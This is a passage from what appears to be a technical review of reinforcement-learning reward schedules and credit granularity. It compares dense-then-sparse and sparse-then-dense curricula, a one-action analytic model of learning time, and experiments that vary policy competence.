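In the same analysis, only 3% to 17% of attempts whose whole-attempt advantage was practically zero contained a segment with a measurable change in value. In the rest, sampling from the middle of the attempt provided nothing to learn from either, as one would expect if coarse and fine credit shrink together. A faster version of the method therefore starts with four continuations at each point and adds four more only where the results differ. Its accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 90.4% for the full method.

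### Changing the reward during training

If the best granularity depends on competence, it should change as the policy improves. Cheng and colleagues shifted from a heuristic toward the original rewards during training, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments, small sampling trees performed better early and larger ones later. Neither result isolates the effect of the credited unit's size. More direct experiments vary how often the agent receives a reward, but their results conflict on whether frequent or infrequent rewards should come first.

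**Dense rewards first.** Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated humanoids and four-legged robots to compete in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The reward at step $t$ was

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,R$$

where $s_t$ rewards basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and $R$ is the result of the match. The weight $\alpha_t$ fell steadily from 1 to 0, typically over the first 10% to 15% of training. Without the dense rewards, the agents couldn't learn, because they hardly ever won by chance. But agents that kept them throughout lost clearly to agents that didn't. In sumo, they merely learned to stand and move toward the center of the ring. In penalty kicks, the kicker carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it.

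These dense rewards didn't have the potential form, so they could change which behavior was best. Removing them corrected this bias, which may explain the improvement even if coarser credit didn't help. Self-play also keeps the final reward informative, because an agent's opponents improve as it does and it continues to both win and lose. On a fixed task, an agent eventually wins almost every time, and the final reward then provides very little information.

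**Sparse rewards first.** Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, recommend the reverse order. They compare it to toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue goals. Their agents first received a reward only for reaching a goal, and later also a potential-based reward for getting closer to it. The table shows the best of three switching times for each order:

| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse |
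|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 168.9 | 142.4 |
| Moving a cart with a pole to a goal | 0.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 1.6 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0.0 | 64.2 | 94.2 | 0.0 |
| Finding a goal in a playroom | 17.5 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

Starting with sparse rewards did best on all four tasks, but the results depended heavily on when the switch happened. With the robot arm, two of the three switching times gave about 65, hardly better than dense rewards throughout. In the landing task, one switching time gave 63.4, far worse than not switching at all. Park and colleagues conclude that the best time to switch is in the first third of training, but they only tried switching about a twelfth, a sixth and a quarter of the way through training.

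They think early exploration gives the agent a better starting point for later training, but the experiments don't test whether competent agents need finer credit. The robot arm never reached its goal with sparse rewards alone, and it also failed when dense rewards ended early, probably because it wasn't yet good enough to reach the goal without them. Bansal and colleagues got good results when they removed dense rewards at a similar point in training, so the share of training completed is a poor guide to when a policy is ready to learn without dense rewards.

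**A model of when schedules help.** Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analyze a task simple enough to calculate. In each episode, the agent chooses one number and should come close to a target. With dense rewards, the penalty grows with the squared distance, so every episode provides useful information. With sparse rewards, the agent earns something only near the target. In the simplest case, if $d$ is the initial distance in units of the target's effective width, the learning time grows roughly as

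$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

With sparse rewards, increasing the distance from four widths to six makes learning take about 10,000 times as long. With dense rewards, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the distance, so the same increase adds about 11% if the agent has to come within a tenth of a width. Schedules therefore help little with dense rewards but can be essential with sparse ones.

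If effort is penalized, the agent can also learn to do nothing, because the target is too far away to influence it. The best schedules avoid this by starting with a wide target and narrowing it as the agent gets closer. Narrowing too early leaves the agent stuck, while a target that stays wide gives it only a weak signal about which way to go. The effective width includes the agent's own random exploration, so more exploration has the same effect as a wider target. This might explain why an initial phase with sparse rewards helped in the toddler experiments, if those agents explored more during it.

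The model supports adjusting feedback to the agent's ability instead of following a fixed schedule. But each episode in the model has only one action, so there is no credit to divide over time. The model also has no critic, and Vastola and colleagues expect that adding one would reduce the problem of sparse rewards.

### Which experiments vary competence alone

A policy's success rate can differ because it has trained for longer, because a task is easier or because the model is larger. These differences are not interchangeable. A small model after training and a large one before training might both solve half of a set of tasks, but for different reasons and with different mistakes. Most of the evidence changes something else along with competence:

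| Comparison | What else changes |
|---|---|
| ProCredit with three models | Model size |
| SDPO with models of different sizes | Model size and the quality of the credit |
| SDPO and GRPO after one and five hours | The policies, which have already learned different things |
| Weighting questions by success rate | The questions |
| Switching rewards at different times | The length of each phase |

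In the one-number task, varying only the initial distance changes how useful the feedback is, not how the learner divides credit. A direct test would be to save one model at several stages of training, for example at success rates of 5%, 50% and 95% on the same tasks. Training would then continue from each stage in separate runs with coarse and fine credit, using equally accurate estimates and the same amount of computation.

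*ForkGRPO* compares granularities of credit at a single stage of training. All variants started from the same trained model and continued for ten updates, with five runs each. The model solved 89.7% of grade-school problems when it learned only by comparing continuations from the same point, and 90.3% when it also received credit for segments. Segment credit slightly improved a policy that was already strong on these problems. Repeating the comparison from an earlier, weaker version of the same model would show whether the gain depends on how good the policy is.
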